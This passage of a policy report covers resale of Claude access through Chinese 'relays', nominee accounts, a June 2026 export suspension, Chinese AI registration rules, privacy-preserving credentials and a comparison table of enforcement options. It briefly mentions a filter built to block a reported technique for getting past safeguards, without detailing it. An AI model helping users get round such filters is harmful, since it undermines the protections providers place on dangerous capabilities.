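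Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time and sends those requests to an older model. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about misuse and more joint research. On 30 June the commerce secretary wrote that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned worldwide the next day.

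Anthropic attributed Fable's return to better filters, not to identity checks on the public. The new filter interrupts harmless programming more often, so honest users bear some of the burden.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a selected group of American companies and federal agencies. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the group at more than 100. This was verified access by institution, with the government approving the list. At about the same time, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

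The suspension presumably also stopped relays from selling the real Fable, since no account could reach it. But it shut out every honest user, and no government could keep that up for long with a popular product.

The legal basis remains debatable. The June order treated a foreigner's access as needing a licence, which is hard to reconcile with Kevin Wolf's view that an API query is not an export. The episode did little to settle the question, because Anthropic complied and the controls ended in less than three weeks.

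### China's rules on relays

China could act against relays directly, because many of their operators and customers live there. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Regulators can also have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese rules.

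The operator of a relay selling Claude would struggle to comply even if they wanted to, because they did not train the model, cannot explain where its training data came from and can control its answers only by filtering them. Qian found that most transfer stations don't register. The authorities seldom punish small ones, which gives operators a reason to stay small or to split a large business among several websites.

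Strict enforcement of China's registration rules could close many of the shops that advertise openly, which would hurt the trade more than another round of account bans by American AI companies. But registration identifies only the operator of a service, so Anthropic still would not know who the account holders or users are. Enforcement would also deprive Chinese developers of a tool they value, so the Chinese government has little reason to help American companies enforce their rules.

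Chinese enforcement could harm some customers as well. A relay that registered would have to answer to the Chinese authorities, and its records contain everything its customers have asked. A dissident would be in more danger using a registered relay than an unregistered one whose operator cares only about money.

### Credentials that prove one fact

Some of the privacy loss from identity checks is avoidable. With a privacy-preserving credential, a person can prove one fact, such as being over 18 or living in a supported country, without showing the document behind it. A government office or bank first checks the person's papers and puts a digitally signed credential on their phone. When a website asks for proof of age, the phone produces a mathematical proof that a trusted issuer signed a credential with a date of birth that meets the age requirement. The website can verify this without receiving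 the person's name or date of birth.

The same technique can enforce a limit of one account per person. The phone holds a secret number and combines it with the name of the service to compute a code. A person always gets the same code for the same service, so Anthropic would notice an attempt to open a second account. OpenAI would receive a different code for that person, and the two companies could not match the two codes. Anthropic could also make a ban last by refusing the code, without learning whom it had banned.

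European Union law requires member states to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. These are meant to let people share selected facts about themselves. Anthropic's current check rejects digital IDs, but accepting such wallets would be an improvement for honest users, because there would be no passport scan to expose in a data breach.

No such credential can stop a willing nominee. The woman in Surabaya is an adult, lives in a supported country and has no other Claude account, so every proof her phone produces is true. She can then hand over the login as before. The black market in Worldcoin's iris scans exploited the same weakness. The limit of one account per person would still force a pool's operator to find more nominees, much as a limit per passport would.

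Privacy also makes some enforcement harder. A provider that doesn't know the nominee's name can't give it to the police after a fraud. Because each company receives a different code, a pool operator banned by Anthropic could use the same nominees at OpenAI. Letting the companies compare codes would prevent this, but it would also let them track ordinary people from one service to another.

### The options compared

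The table assumes that nominees have genuine documents and are willing to hand over their accounts.

| Option | Whom it identifies | Effect on a pool of nominee accounts | Cost to honest users | Legal status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every paying user | The opener, and the payer if the names must match | Small; larger with a limit of one account per person | Document and face scan for all subscribers; some people excluded | Companies may choose it, within privacy law |
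| Trusted access for dangerous capabilities | An organisation or a vetted specialist | Keeps most nominees out of those capabilities; ordinary resale continues | Low for most people; applications and refusals for specialists | Voluntary company programmes |
| Repeated checks during use | The opener, at intervals | Potentially large if nominees are hard to find again | Interrupted work and more face scans | Companies may choose it, within privacy law |
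| Duties on clouds and authorised resellers | The paying business, and sometimes its customers | Strong against cloud credits and enterprise contracts; little against consumer plans | Paperwork, and names passed along the chain | Possible by contract; US cloud proposal of 2024 stalled |
| Sharing of fraud signals | Nobody by name; links accounts | Moderate, until operators separate their cards and servers | One mistake can spread to several services | Narrow sharing probably lawful; protective bill introduced in July 2026 |
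| Controls on rented chips | Data centres' large customers and their owners | Almost none | Compliance work for data centres and suppliers | Rule in force since 19 November; Remote Access Security Act still a proposal in mid-November |
| Lists and sanctions for distillers | Laboratories and their suppliers | Little against small relays; some pressure on large companies | Screening by cloud companies; risks for research and open-weight products | H.R. 8283 not passed by mid-November; parts of the BLADE Act in defence-bill talks |
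| NIST guidance on distillation | Nobody directly | Depends on what companies adopt | Depends on what companies adopt | Bill in committee; guidance would be voluntary |
| Export controls on a model | Users by nationality, if the provider can establish it | Complete while the provider suspends the model for everyone | Very high: everyone lost access in June | Lifted on 30 June 2026 |
| Chinese registration of AI services | The relay operator | Could close many relays if enforced | Loss of access, and exposure to the state | In force, but lightly enforced against small relays |
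| Credentials that prove one fact | The opener, without a name | Little, beyond a limit of one account per person | Low for people who can get one | EU wallets due by the end of 2026; Anthropic's check rejects digital IDs |
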